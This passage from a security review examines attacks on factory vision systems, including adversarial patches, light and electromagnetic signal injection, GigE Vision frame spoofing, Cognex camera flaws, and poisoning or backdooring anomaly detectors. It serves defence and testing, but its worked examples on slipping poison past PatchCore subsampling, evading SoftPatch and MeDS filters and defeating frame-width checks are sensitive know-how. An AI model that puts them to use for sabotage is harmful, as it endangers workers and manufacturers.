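*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found the opposite for detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. Printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against them. Distance probably matters here. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, and brighter light also weakened the patches.

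In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) varied one condition at a time in a fixed indoor scene, so their work is more informative about factories. They printed patches on ordinary paper and placed them among objects such as a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. A patch of about 7 cm on the bottle cut YOLOv5's confidence in detecting the bottle from 0.67 to 0. A larger patch, designed to suppress detections elsewhere in the scene, worked against YOLOv3 when turned by up to about 40 degrees around two of its axes, but only about 20 degrees around the third.

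Simulation predicted these effects of angle fairly well but was much worse at predicting the effects of light. In simulation, the large patch worked at every brightness tested. In the physical tests, it stopped working when the light was bright enough to turn parts of the image pure white, and also failed under lamp colours from blue to magenta. An attacker who relies on EOT with simulated lighting may therefore print a patch that doesn't work under real lighting.

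Schack and colleagues also measured the difference directly. With the patch in a real scene under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40, but it reached only 0.14 when software imitated the same light. The simulation therefore made the patch look much stronger than it was, a discrepancy they report as about 64%. Some of this may be due to poor imitation, since the network that adjusted the colours had learned from only 23 pictures.

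In the trade press, Amos misreports this figure, telling manufacturers that environmental factors can cut patch success rates by up to 64% in field tests. The 64% matches Schack and colleagues' comparison of a real lamp with a simulated one, an indoor experiment that did not measure a fall in success rate. Amos also says that a 2025 system called MAGIC fools detectors in "real factory scenes". Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) did not test MAGIC in a factory; they used pictures from car-mounted cameras and places such as a bus stop, a road beside a college and a parking area.

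MAGIC uses language models to design a patch for a particular scene, and aims for an image that people see as abstract art but a detector identifies as a stop sign. One model writes a prompt for an image generator, another chooses the patch's position and size, and a third checks the result. The process repeats if the patch doesn't fool the detector or looks out of place. Across six digital scenes, the success rate averaged over three detectors ranged from 79% to 91%. In one scene, it fell from 81% to 59% when the confidence threshold for counting a detection was raised from 0.5 to 0.8. The outdoor tests were individual demonstrations, and the detections in them mostly had lower confidence.

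A factory version of this attack would stop the machine by making a detector report a person who isn't there, but it would not hide a defect. For a plant, Xing and colleagues' more useful finding is that the attack's success depends on the background. The detector identified one patch from an earlier method as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene but missed it in another. A photograph of the place where the patch will go therefore helps an attacker a lot, and a photograph of an inspection station stays accurate for much longer than one of a street.

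### Light that flickers

An attacker who controls the lamp can attack a vision model without putting anything on the part. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. If the lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, they see ordinary lighting, but some rows of the image receive more light than others, which creates stripes. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) calculated stripes that made a classifier output a label of their choice, with success rates of up to 84%.

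*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied this attack to traffic signs. A sign grows and shifts in the image as a car approaches, which makes the flicker harder to time. A part that stops in the same place under a fixed camera doesn't pose that problem. But a camera with a global shutter exposes every row at once, so flicker changes the brightness of the whole image and leaves no stripes. Plants often choose such cameras anyway because a rolling shutter distorts moving parts.

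### Signals that bypass the lens

Inside a camera, light frees electric charge in each pixel. A circuit turns the charge into a small voltage, amplifies it and converts it into a number. Until that conversion, anything that changes the voltage changes the picture. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that cables and circuit traces can pick up radio waves as an antenna does, and that the unwanted signal then adds to the real one. For pixel i, which the camera reads at time tᵢ, the result is roughly:

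recorded value = light signal(i) + interference(tᵢ)

The converter receives the sum of the pixel signal and the interference, and can't separate the two. Since the camera reads the pixels in a fixed order, interference that varies over time becomes a pattern across the image. Constant interference brightens or darkens the whole image, and a regular oscillation produces stripes. An attacker who can match the camera's timing can draw a shape in the image.

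*DPhil the Future*, a University of Oxford article, describes how Köhler, Baker and Martinovic demonstrated this on two cameras with CCD sensors, an older technology that passes charge from pixel to pixel towards an output circuit. They put each camera in a dark, shielded box with an antenna about 3 cm away. For a practical test, they chose barcode scanning, which is used in manufacturing and logistics. Random noise reduced the share of barcodes read to 1% under the settings that most favoured the attack. With longer exposure, the bars stood out more clearly from the background and the attack lost much of its effect, so a well-exposed image is a partial defence.

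*GhostShot*, a 2025 paper by Ren, Jiang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference, showed that an attack could produce recognisable pictures in normal light, rather than just noise. The attack worked on all 15 CCD cameras they tested, each in its original metal case. Nine were analogue surveillance cameras, and the other six were digital models, including one from the industrial camera maker Basler. The digital cameras were harder to affect. Their strongest brightening ranged from 41 to 103 levels out of 255, compared with 114 to 156 on the analogue ones.

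In one demonstration, more than ten scanning systems read a QR code that existed only in the interference. In another, Ren and colleagues added a person to 60 dark scenes, and three detectors reported a person in every scene. They could also hide objects behind stripes in the image. Adding false fires and hiding real ones reduced a YOLOv5 fire detector's accuracy from 83% to 21% on one set of images. However, these demonstrations used an analogue surveillance camera that faced a monitor, with the antenna 7 cm away. The effect weakened steadily as they moved the antenna out to 60 cm.

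Most new cameras use CMOS sensors, which convert charge to voltage at each pixel, and Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras. Other attacks target other stages, so CMOS cameras are not safe from interference in general. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) produced controlled glitches by disturbing the transmission of the image signal. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* found that false colours survived the camera's image processing and led object detectors to make significant errors.

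*CamPI* (CVPR 2026) sends the signal through the camera's power supply instead of the air. Variations in the supply reach the imaging circuit and appear as stripes in the image. The researchers simulated these stripes to search for patterns that mislead a classifier, then injected the corresponding signals into real cameras. The search worked in white-box and black-box settings, with seven classifiers tested in simulation, and the physical tests showed that the stripes could disrupt recognition. But the researchers counted any change of label as a success, whether or not the new label would help a saboteur.

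*CamPI* is relevant to factories because its attack reaches the camera through the power cable. A metal case can keep an antenna at a distance, but the cable has to pass through the case. An attacker might be able to work on the cable well away from the camera, where nobody expects an attack on the image.

### What changes inside a plant

Factory conditions affect these attacks in different ways, as the table shows.

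| Condition | What it makes harder | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera and part position | Little, once the attacker knows the view | Optimising a patch for one view |
| Constant lighting | Using a patch made for other light | Correcting the printed colours for this lamp |
| Camera close to the part | Little | Filling more of the image with a small patch |
| Enclosed station | Bringing in a lamp, projector or antenna | Nothing, but it also doesn't keep out a patch on the part |

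In the earlier example with three angles, EOT did not select the specialised patch because it failed on turned parts. If a fixture holds every part straight, that patch becomes the best choice and lowers the score by 0.70 instead of 0.45. A predictable station therefore helps an attacker who knows it, such as a contractor who has photographed it. A supplier who has never seen the station must guess the lamp and camera settings, which Schack and colleagues found hardest to simulate.

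The printed-patch results above are weak evidence about defect inspection, because those experiments attacked classifiers and object detectors, not anomaly detectors. Good castings don't have stickers on them, so an anomaly detector would tend to flag one. To hide a crack, the sticker's pattern would have to make the sticker itself look normal and also lower the crack's anomaly score. To cause a false reject, any odd sticker might be enough. A supplier could also hide a crack by filling it and painting over it, which takes no knowledge of the model.

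Robot guidance systems are more exposed because they often use the kind of object detector that the patch experiments defeated, and because an extra label on a box or card doesn't count as a fault. Jia and colleagues' result probably applies best to stations where people hand objects to a robot, provided the attacker can obtain the model or a close copy.

People detection falls somewhere in between. When Schack and colleagues faced a patch toward the camera, YOLOv5's confidence in detecting a person in their picture fell from 0.70 to 0.19, but it recovered to about 0.6 when they turned the patch 60 degrees sideways. A worker who walks and turns would probably be detected in some frames. Whether the machine then stops in time depends on how many frames the software needs to react.

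Interference through the air is the least convincing threat to an enclosed station. In the simplified formula that Ren and colleagues use, the required power grows with the square of the distance, so moving the antenna from 7 cm to 70 cm away takes 100 times the power. An insider who can hide an antenna within a hand's breadth of the camera can usually reach its plug and data cable too. Interference would give them an innocent explanation, though, because plants are full of motors and welding equipment, and a technician who sees stripes in the image will suspect those first.

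Plants can test some of this directly. Amos recommends printing known adversarial patterns before accepting a system, sticking them on representative parts, and running them down the line while varying light, camera angle, conveyor speed and part orientation. Schack and colleagues' results support using real prints under the real lamp, because simulated lighting could overstate or understate a patch's effect. But patterns made for a different model may fail because they don't transfer, so testing for weakness to a targeted attack requires patches made for the plant's own model and station.

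## How well protected are industrial cameras and their networks?

An intruder gains more from taking over a camera that inspects its own images. A smart camera takes the picture, inspects it and signals the result to the machine, all in one housing, so an intruder who takes it over can reach the picture, the inspection threshold and the result. A streaming camera only sends pictures to a computer, which inspects them. Balluff's *BVS CA-GT Technical Documentation*, the manual for a family of streaming cameras, states that the devices do no object detection or classification. Taking over a streaming camera therefore gives access only to the pictures, but these also have to cross a network to reach the computer.

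### Control messages and image data

Many streaming cameras use GigE Vision, a 2006 standard for sending images over ordinary Ethernet cables. A3, the trade association that owns the standard, counts hundreds of compliant products on its *GigE Vision* page. The standard's control protocol, GVCP, lets a computer find a camera and change settings such as exposure time or image width, while its stream protocol, GVSP, carries the images.

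*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes how a camera sends a frame over the network. A leader packet gives the frame's number, size and time, a series of packets carries the raw pixels row by row, and a trailer marks the end. In the paper's tests, one frame of 1,936 by 1,216 pixels filled 263 pixel packets. The standard leaves it to the receiving software to check that frame numbers rise. The default software from the camera maker Allied Vision did not check them, while MATLAB's image toolbox raised an error when an old frame was sent again. Whether a replay attack works could therefore depend on which receiving software a plant uses.

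The GigE Vision protocol offers very little protection of its own. Balluff lists two known limitations of its cameras: control and image traffic is unencrypted, and no authentication (proof of who is sending) protects the settings, so anyone with network or physical access might be able to change them. The protocol does let one program reserve a camera. Basler's documentation page *PLCamera.GevCCPEnum* describes an "exclusive" setting that stops other programs from reading from or writing to the camera. This keeps programs from interfering with each other but doesn't verify that the first one is legitimate. A second program can ask to take over with a "control switchover key". Wireshark's *Display Filter Reference* lists this key as a 32-bit number that Wireshark, a traffic-analysis program, can decode. Since the messages are unencrypted, an eavesdropper could presumably read the key too.

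GigE Vision 3.0, which the standard's committee approved on 17 April 2026, adds a faster streaming protocol. A3 lists the main changes in every version since 2.0, and none concerns security. In A3's *RoCEv2 Integration into GigE Vision Standard*, written before the release, the committee's chair said the existing control protocol would stay. Balluff's manual, which covers versions 1.0 to 3.0, lists the new streaming protocol as unencrypted. The new protocol writes images into the computer's memory, bypassing the operating system, so monitoring software that relies on the operating system to capture network traffic would probably miss these images.

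Balluff leaves protection to whoever builds the system, and advises an isolated network with firewalls. The same manual cites IEC 62443-4-1, a standard for secure product development, so a camera can be developed under that standard and still accept settings from unknown senders. The industry has begun to discuss the problem, mainly because of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The European Machine Vision Association's *Wrap-Up IVSM Spring Meeting Prague* (2026) reports that many of the working groups that write camera standards discussed the law's possible effects.

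### False frames in a test car

Peri and Wool built a tool that sends false frames over GigE Vision and tested it in a Kia Niro fitted with a compliant camera. In their scenario, an attacker who wants to stop a vehicle and rob it has taken over a device on the car's Ethernet network, but can't reach the better-defended network that carries commands to the brakes. The attacker instead sends the driver-assistance software false frames showing a stop sign, so that the software brakes the car. The experiment used an object detector in place of that software, and the car did not brake.

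The tool could silence the camera and send whole false frames in its place. It could also replace a stripe of a real frame by sending forged packets that reached the computer before the real ones. The stealthiest version copied a stripe from the previous real frame and added only the stop sign, so the rest of the picture looked normal. The object detector needed only 135 of the 1,216 rows to recognise the sign reliably, and 65 for a red light.

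Peri and Wool first tried to detect the false frames passively. Some checks looked for wrong image sizes, frame numbers or timestamps, but an attacker who listens to the real traffic can copy or continue those values. Other checks compared each picture with the one before. On the team's own recordings, comparing colours perfectly separated whole false frames containing a stop sign from real ones. But when only a small patch changed, neither the colour check nor one that tracked the movement of distinctive points did better than guessing on a large public set of driving videos.

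Their active defence has a separate unit request a slightly different image width for every frame, at random, and check that the frame arrives at that width. The colour pattern on the sensor repeats every two pixels, so the widths differ in steps of two. With b random bits per frame there are 2ᵇ possible widths, and three bits give eight, from 1,936 pixels down to 1,922. Because the camera sometimes applied a change one frame late, the unit accepted either of the last two widths. The chance of catching a single false frame of fixed width is then:

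P(detection) = (1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

The formula gives 25%, 56% and 77% for one, two and three bits. The measured rates across all the driving conditions were somewhat lower, at 17%, 43% and 73%.

A false stripe or patch doesn't raise this alarm, because the genuine leader packet still gives the right width. However, rows cut for the wrong width slide sideways down the picture and their colours shift, so the detector usually fails to recognise the sign. With three bits, no run of successful stripes or patches lasted longer than 0.15 seconds, and no run of whole false frames escaped detection for longer than 0.2 seconds. Peri and Wool scaled these times from a camera running at 5 frames a second to one running at 20. To stop a car, the sign must appear continuously for at least 2.58 seconds, far longer than any of these runs.

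### What carries over to a factory

Factories use the same protocol, and attackers have the same reason to use it. An intruder on the camera network who can't reach the PLC can still feed false pictures to the computer that sends it instructions. A false picture of a person could halt a machine, and an old picture of an empty floor could keep one running while someone is nearby.

The margin of safety doesn't carry over to the many inspection stations that judge a part from a single picture, whereas a car has to see the sign in about 52 frames in a row. The three-bit defence missed 27% of Peri and Wool's whole false frames. A saboteur who needs one bad part to pass might accept those odds, but one who wants to get a whole batch through would almost certainly set off the alarm.

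If an attacker pastes a strip of clean metal at the wrong width over a crack in the image, the sheared rows will probably look abnormal to an anomaly detector, and the system will reject the part anyway. This helps prevent missed defects, but an attacker who wants false rejects can cause them with the distortion alone.

Comparing successive pictures is less useful on a production line than on a road. A false stop sign changes a street scene abruptly, but a stored picture of a good part looks much like the genuine picture the computer expects. Peri and Wool's check for identical frames would catch a single image sent repeatedly, but perhaps not a rotating set of old ones.

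Two of Peri and Wool's assumptions also look weak in a plant. The first is that an attacker has no time to capture the current frame, alter it and send it on. At 20 frames a second the attacker has 50 milliseconds, but on a line that inspects a part every few seconds they may have far longer, unless the software rejects late pictures. The second is that the attacker can't listen to the control channel. Peri and Wool concede that an attacker who can read the width requests could defeat the defence by keeping one false picture ready for each width. In GigE Vision those requests are unencrypted and normally use the same cable as the images.

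A cryptographically authenticated connection between the camera and the computer would deal with all of these cases, provided neither device is compromised. Peri and Wool consider this defence more comprehensive than their own but much more complex. Theirs needs no change to the camera or the driver-assistance software.

*Hardware-Assisted Security Enhancements for an FPGA-ARM Embedded Vision System in IoT Applications* (Sledevič and Andriukaitis, 2026) suggests that an industrial camera system can include security checks with little extra hardware. The checks run on a programmable chip that receives images from the camera and passes them to the network. They used about 1.6% of the chip's logic and did not slow a stream of 100 frames a second. In simulation, they caught replayed, corrupted and missing frames and rejected commands that lacked a valid token.

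Those simulated attacks were simple, though. The replay check flags only frames whose number fails to rise, so an old picture with a fresh number would pass. The integrity check uses a checksum without a secret key, so an attacker can change the picture and recalculate the checksum. Only the design's optional encryption core, which also authenticates the data, would stop a capable intruder on the network.

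### The Cognex vulnerabilities

On 18 September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware*, a warning about smart cameras from Cognex, an American maker of machine-vision equipment. The warning covers the In-Sight 2000, 7000, 8000 and 9000 series and In-Sight Explorer, the Windows program that configures them. All versions from 5.x through 6.5.1 are vulnerable. Nozomi Networks, which sells security monitoring for factories, found nine flaws while examining one model, the IS2000M-120, and Cognex confirmed the full list of affected products.

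The flaws are familiar from ordinary software:

- Two expose sensitive information, including login details, in unprotected network traffic.
- One is a password built into software that anyone can download, and another lets an attacker reuse captured login data.
- Four are errors in permissions, among them a restriction that the Windows program enforces but the camera does not.
- One allows failed logins to knock out a management service.

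CISA warns that an attacker could steal credentials, modify files, read sensitive information or put a device out of service. It rates the built-in password 8.0 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needs no account and little skill to exploit that flaw, but must be on a neighbouring network and needs a legitimate user to do something first. Nozomi Networks found that an outsider on the camera's network segment could take full control of the device, as could a user with restricted rights. Someone with limited access to the engineering workstation could tamper with the camera's backups, which include the inspection jobs it runs. The altered jobs would take effect when an administrator restored the backup.

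Cognex does not plan to patch the affected cameras. It describes them as legacy systems "not intended for new applications" and advises owners to move to its In-Sight 2800, 3800 or 8900 series. According to Nozomi Networks, the model it tested was still on sale when it published its findings. SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking* notes that the cameras are usually on closed networks, not directly reachable from the internet, but that replacing equipment in a plant is often difficult. Owners who keep the cameras have to rely on firewalls, separate networks and protected remote access.

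When CISA published these flaws, it said it had received no reports of public exploitation. Nozomi Networks discusses stopped production and process errors but does not report an experiment in which a hacked camera passed bad parts. But anyone with full control of a camera that decides by itself which parts pass could presumably change those decisions.

### Intrusion compared with adversarial examples

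The table compares intrusion, such as the Cognex flaws allow, with adversarial examples.

| | Intrusion | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The camera's network, a workstation or a user account | The image data, or the part and the scene |
| Skill | Ordinary hacking, sometimes at low difficulty | Knowledge of the model or a close substitute, and a pattern that survives the camera |
| Visibility | Changed settings, unexpected logins or repeated pictures, if anyone checks | Faint noise in a stored image, or a pattern on the part; settings stay the same |
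| Effect | Can control every result until someone notices, or stop the line | Often uncertain, and can vary with the part, angle and light |

An attacker who is already in the network therefore seldom needs an adversarial example. However, firewalls can't stop an adversarial patch attached to a casting, because it reaches the vision model through the camera's normal images.

Making the model robust does nothing against intrusion, because robustness is a property of one step in the chain. Suppose a manufacturer could guarantee that no change within the perturbation budget moves an anomaly score by more than 0.05. A cracked casting scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50, so no permitted change to the image can get it through. An intruder has at least three ways around the guarantee:

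- **Threshold.** They raise it to 0.96. The model still scores the crack at about 0.90, and the system passes the part.
- **Recipe.** This is the stored set of instructions for one product, which Cognex calls a job. The intruder changes the area to inspect, and the model never receives the pixels that show the crack.
- **Input stream.** They substitute a picture of a sound casting, which scores 0.10. The guarantee covers only pictures close to the original, and 0.10 is the right score for the picture that arrived.

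The model works correctly in all three cases, so a robustness test would find nothing wrong. Running a casting with a known crack through the station at irregular times would test the whole chain instead. As with Peri and Wool's random widths, the plant creates a change that the attacker can't easily predict and checks that it comes out at the other end. An intruder who recognised the test casting could let its real picture through, so the plant would have to vary the castings as well as the times.

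## How can training data and pre-trained models be poisoned?

An attacker can poison a model once, before or between training runs, and the effect remains after the attacker has gone, whereas an intruder who forges verdicts has to stay in the network or keep coming back. Poisoning also leaves the camera, threshold and network settings unchanged, so checking the configuration won't reveal it.

### Where the images and networks come from

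To build an inspection model, engineers usually collect images on the line, and somebody sorts out the bad parts. An attacker who works there or supplies the parts can poison this data without touching a file, by running a flawed part past the camera during collection, provided nobody sorts it out as bad. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, describes a similar attack outdoors, in which somebody puts stickers on stop signs and hopes that a future training set will include photographs of them.

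If an outside firm labels the images, its staff can label a cracked part as good. Engineers may add pictures from public collections, which can contain wrong labels even without an attacker. In *SoftPatch*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the training images for one product in BTAD, a public industrial dataset, and found many small scratches on supposedly perfect parts.

Most builders also download a network that somebody else trained. PatchCore and AnomalyDINO use such a network unchanged to turn image patches into features, so whoever controls the download can influence every anomaly score.

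The last route is retraining, which becomes necessary as lamps age and products change. The easiest new images to collect are the ones the system has already accepted. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists unsafe retraining as a source of corrupt data, along with compromised logs, labelling errors and manipulated process records.

### One bad feature in the memory bank

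Leaving out a final correction, PatchCore scores a patch with feature f by its distance to the nearest feature in its memory bank M:

s(f) = min over m in M of ‖f − m‖

Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a crack produces a feature 5.0 away from the nearest stored one, so the system rejects the part. If one image of a similar crack had got into the training set, and the bank held a feature from it only 0.3 away from the new crack's, the minimum distance would drop to 0.3 and the part would pass. PatchCore's correction multiplies the distance by a factor below 1, so it can't raise 0.3 above the threshold.

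For the attack to work, the poisoned image has to supply a close match for every patch of the crack, because a crack usually covers several patches and PatchCore bases the image's score on the most anomalous one. The poisoned image's features also have to survive subsampling, which PatchCore uses to shrink the bank and save memory and time. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PatchCore, describes a greedy rule for subsampling. The rule repeatedly adds the feature farthest from everything already in the reduced bank, so that rare but legitimate surfaces stay represented.

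Unfortunately, the same rule favours the poison. The crack is at least 5.0 from every good feature and the poisoned feature is 0.3 from the crack, so the poisoned feature is at least 4.7 from every good one. Until the rule selects it, it has a gap of at least 4.7 and takes precedence over any good feature with a smaller gap. It stays out only if the bank fills up first with features that are even more isolated. (PatchCore measures these distances in a compressed form that roughly preserves them.)

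A random subsample of 10% would have a one in ten chance of keeping a single poisoned feature, so the attacker would need about 22 near-copies for a 90% chance that at least one survives.

Adding images to a full bank can only lower scores, so this attack causes missed defects. To cause false rejects, an attacker would have to delete good images or displace their features from the reduced bank.

If the plant retrains its model, an attacker can carry out the attack without access to the training files. Suppose the plant adds every accepted image to the bank. The attacker sends a part with a faint mark, 1.9 from the nearest good feature, and it passes. After the next update, a stronger mark in the same direction, 3.8 from the good features, is 1.9 from the stored mark, so it passes too. After another update, the real crack at 5.0 is 1.2 from the stronger mark, so it also passes. In practice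 the attacker would have to guess these distances, but smaller steps would make each marked part more likely to pass.

### Accidental contamination is a poor guide to sabotage

The SoftPatch experiments show the same effect on whole datasets. Jiang and colleagues added defective images to the training sets of MVTec AD at a noise ratio of 10%. When they left those images out of the test, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.4%, less than a point below its result with clean training data. When they included them, the AUROC was 68.3% overall and 44.1% for hazelnuts, which is worse than chance.

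The defects in MVTec AD look very different from each other, so a stored scratch does little to hide a dent. A plant that had tested the contaminated model on other defects would have seen 98.4% and probably been satisfied. The 68.3% figure overstates the damage a saboteur could expect, though, because the test included the same pictures as the training set, whereas a later batch of cracked parts would only resemble the poisoned images.

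Replacing the greedy rule with random subsampling raised the result on recurring defects to 89.6%. On clean data, this version did worse than the greedy one, at about 91% compared with 99%. It also kept 1% of the features instead of 10%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the greedy rule.

Contamination has a smaller effect in tests on more realistic images. Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4%, 8% and 16% of the good training images with defective ones, across 15 categories from three datasets. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 89.2% to 87.3%, 86.3% and 84.7% respectively. Its score for outlining defects dropped sooner, from 91.4% to 81.9% at 4% contamination.

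Newer detectors are vulnerable too. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, 2026) contaminated up to 40% of the MVTec AD training images. The score of Dinomaly, a recent leading model, fell from 99.6% to 95.2% at a noise ratio of 10% and to 87.4% at 40%, although another table in the paper gives the last figure as 90.5%. The contaminating images were also in the test set.

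In all three studies, the experimenters chose the bad images without trying to hide a particular defect. This is a fair model of careless sorting, although the amounts are high. If 2% of the parts on a line are bad and inspectors miss a quarter of them, about 0.5% of the "good" images would be bad. The studies are a poor model of sabotage because a saboteur cares about one kind of defect and may need only a few images of it, which might not change the detector's average performance. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment plant and included injections chosen for their similarity. Performance on clean data didn't predict which detectors would withstand contamination, but these were process measurements, so the result may not apply to images.

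### Flipped labels, correct labels and triggers

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label, for example from "cracked" to "good". For a detector that trains only on good parts, this means putting a bad part in the training folder, as in the worked example. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image and leaves a correct label on it. A reviewer finds no mistake in the label and may see nothing odd in the image. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes poisoning changes that were barely visible and concludes that people can't find them by looking.

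An attacker can plant a backdoor through data by adding a trigger to some of the training images. The share of images poisoned is called the poisoning rate. The attacker may flip the labels of those images or leave them correct. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What an ordinary accuracy test shows |
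|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels, or which folder an image goes into | A drop after many random flips; little or nothing if the flips concern one defect that the test lacks |
| Clean-label poisoning | The content of some training images | Often little, if the attack targets a few particular inputs |
| Backdoor planted through data | Some images with a trigger, and perhaps their labels | Near-normal accuracy, because test images lack the trigger |
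| Backdoored model from a supplier | The whole training process | Near-normal accuracy, and the buyer may have no training images to check |

*BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) compared several of these options on one image anomaly detector, DeepSAD. DeepSAD learns from labelled good and bad examples to place normal images near a central point, and scores a new image by its distance from that point. The trigger was a white square in each corner. In the main test, one handwritten digit counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies.

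| Training | AUROC without trigger | Anomalies with trigger that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 0% |
| Trigger on normal images, labels correct | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| Trigger on anomalies, labels flipped to normal | 98.5% | 84.8% |
| Trigger on normal images, plus a changed training objective | 96.2% | 97.1% |

The four models would have scored almost the same on an accuracy test. The clean-label data had little effect on its own, probably because it taught the model that white squares are harmless while the anomaly itself remained visible. To get from 4.3% to 97.1%, the attacker also had to control the training, as a malicious service provider would. This training pushed images with the trigger close to the normal ones and kept the anomalies from drifting too far away, so that the trigger could pull them back inside the threshold.

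The attack was easier to notice on harder pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of subjects such as cars and birds, the same method cut the AUROC from 77.4% to 67.5%, a drop that a buyer with a reference result would probably question. The attack's success rate there was 86.7%, but the attack didn't account for all of it, because the clean model already let 26.6% of the triggered anomalies through.

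PatchCore should resist a clean-label trigger for a similar reason. The squares would closely match features in the bank, but the patches over the crack would still be 5.0 away from their nearest match. Each feature also reflects some of the area around its patch, so a trigger right beside the crack might have an effect.

None of the BadSAD tests used industrial images. Earlier in 2024, *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* described research on backdoors in anomaly detectors as very limited. The steel-inspection paper mentioned earlier applies poisoning to defect detection. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) planted a backdoor in a fault classifier, which stayed accurate on clean data but failed when the trigger was present. But it poisoned 10% to 40% of the data, which an outsider would struggle to do.

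Some industrial researchers leave out poisoning. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) concentrated on evasion in a simulated chemical plant, on the ground that evasion needs no insider. That reasoning seems too quick, because a labelling firm or the publisher of a popular network could poison data or models from outside the factory.

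### Poisoned models, and a robot that dropped its screws

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is to train a model that contains one and then sell it or give it away. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a mushroom detector with a hidden trigger and delivers it to customers. The backdoor doesn't change the network's design, so a buyer can't find it by inspecting the model's structure.

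The publisher of a poisoned general-purpose network doesn't know which products the factory will inspect. Suppose the network turns any patch with a certain sticker into one fixed, unusual feature. The factory's memory bank wouldn't contain that feature, so the sticker would cause false rejects. To hide a crack, the attacker would have to make the network output features that count as normal for that product, which is probably harder without images from the plant. This argument follows from how PatchCore scores images, but confirming it would take an experiment on an industrial detector.

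The most direct industrial evidence on backdoors concerns robot arms. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn camera images directly into movements, using demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. They poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the set. In each, they placed an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the scene and changed part of the movement so that the arm dropped the item it was lifting.

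Researchers tested the attack in two tasks on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In each set of ten attempts, the arms completed the task eight to ten times without the trigger object and carried out the attack eight to ten times with it. An arm can drop a screw or close its gripper on a hand without exceeding its safety limits, so those limits don't prevent such attacks.

Ten attempts per setting is a small sample, and the paper gives no results for a model trained on clean demonstrations, so it can't show that the poisoning left normal performance unharmed. Still, it shows that five bad demonstrations can be enough to poison a model on real industrial hardware, at least when the training set has about 50 demonstrations.

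### Keeping poison out

A provenance record lists each image's capture time, camera and labeller, and the training runs that used it. It should include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The hash reveals whether an image was replaced later, provided the attacker can't also rewrite the record. It doesn't reveal a wrong label, such as "good" on an unaltered photo of a cracked part. For a downloaded network, a matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not whether the publisher poisoned it.

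Access controls limit who could do this. A plant can bar whoever labels an image from approving it for training, and can keep accepted images out of the training set until someone has examined the parts. The second rule breaks the retraining chain described above if the examination can find the faint marks. Neither rule protects against a poisoned download.

Outlier filtering removes training features that don't fit with the rest. SoftPatch compares the density around each feature with the density around its six nearest neighbours, and discards the most isolated 15% before PatchCore's greedy rule is applied. It keeps the healthy areas of a contaminated image, as does its successor, *SoftPatch+* (2024). With recurring defects in the training set, this approach raised the AUROC from 68.3% to 98.2%. Safarov and colleagues found that SoftPatch's performance fell as contamination rose, to 93.6%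 at a noise ratio of 40%.

Their own method, MeDS, first builds 100 small banks, each with a random tenth of the features, and averages the distances. In the worked example, the poisoned feature would be in about ten of the banks. The crack's average distance would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.53, so the system would still reject the part. MeDS then trains a network on these averages and refines it on the images that look cleanest. With MeDS added, Dinomaly scored 99.2% on MVTec AD at 40% contamination. On clean VisA images, adding MeDS lowered its score by about one point.

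Both filters assume that poison is rare, so an attacker might evade them by adding many similar bad images. SoftPatch's comparison with six neighbours might miss seven or more nearly identical images, because they form their own dense cluster. For MeDS, ten independent copies in the full set would put at least one copy in about 65% of the small banks it averages over, lowering the crack's average distance to 1.94, just under the threshold. This calculation covers only the first step of MeDS, and later steps might still catch the copies. The published tests used randomly chosen defects, so they don't show how well either filter withstands an attacker who knows about it.

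The scores are perhaps more useful for deciding which images to inspect first. Safarov and colleagues ranked the training images from most to least suspicious, and a reviewer following their ranking could find all the contaminated images after checking far fewer than with Dinomaly's own scores.

A plant can use trusted reference parts in two ways. It can build the bank only from parts it has measured by other means. The detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked did well on clean laboratory images with only 16 stored pictures, few enough to check every part by hand, but real production lines vary more and would probably need more pictures. The plant can also keep a set of parts with known defects and test the detector on them after every retraining. This would expose the crack in the worked example only if the set included a similar crack, and it would miss a backdoor unless the trigger happened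 to be in view.
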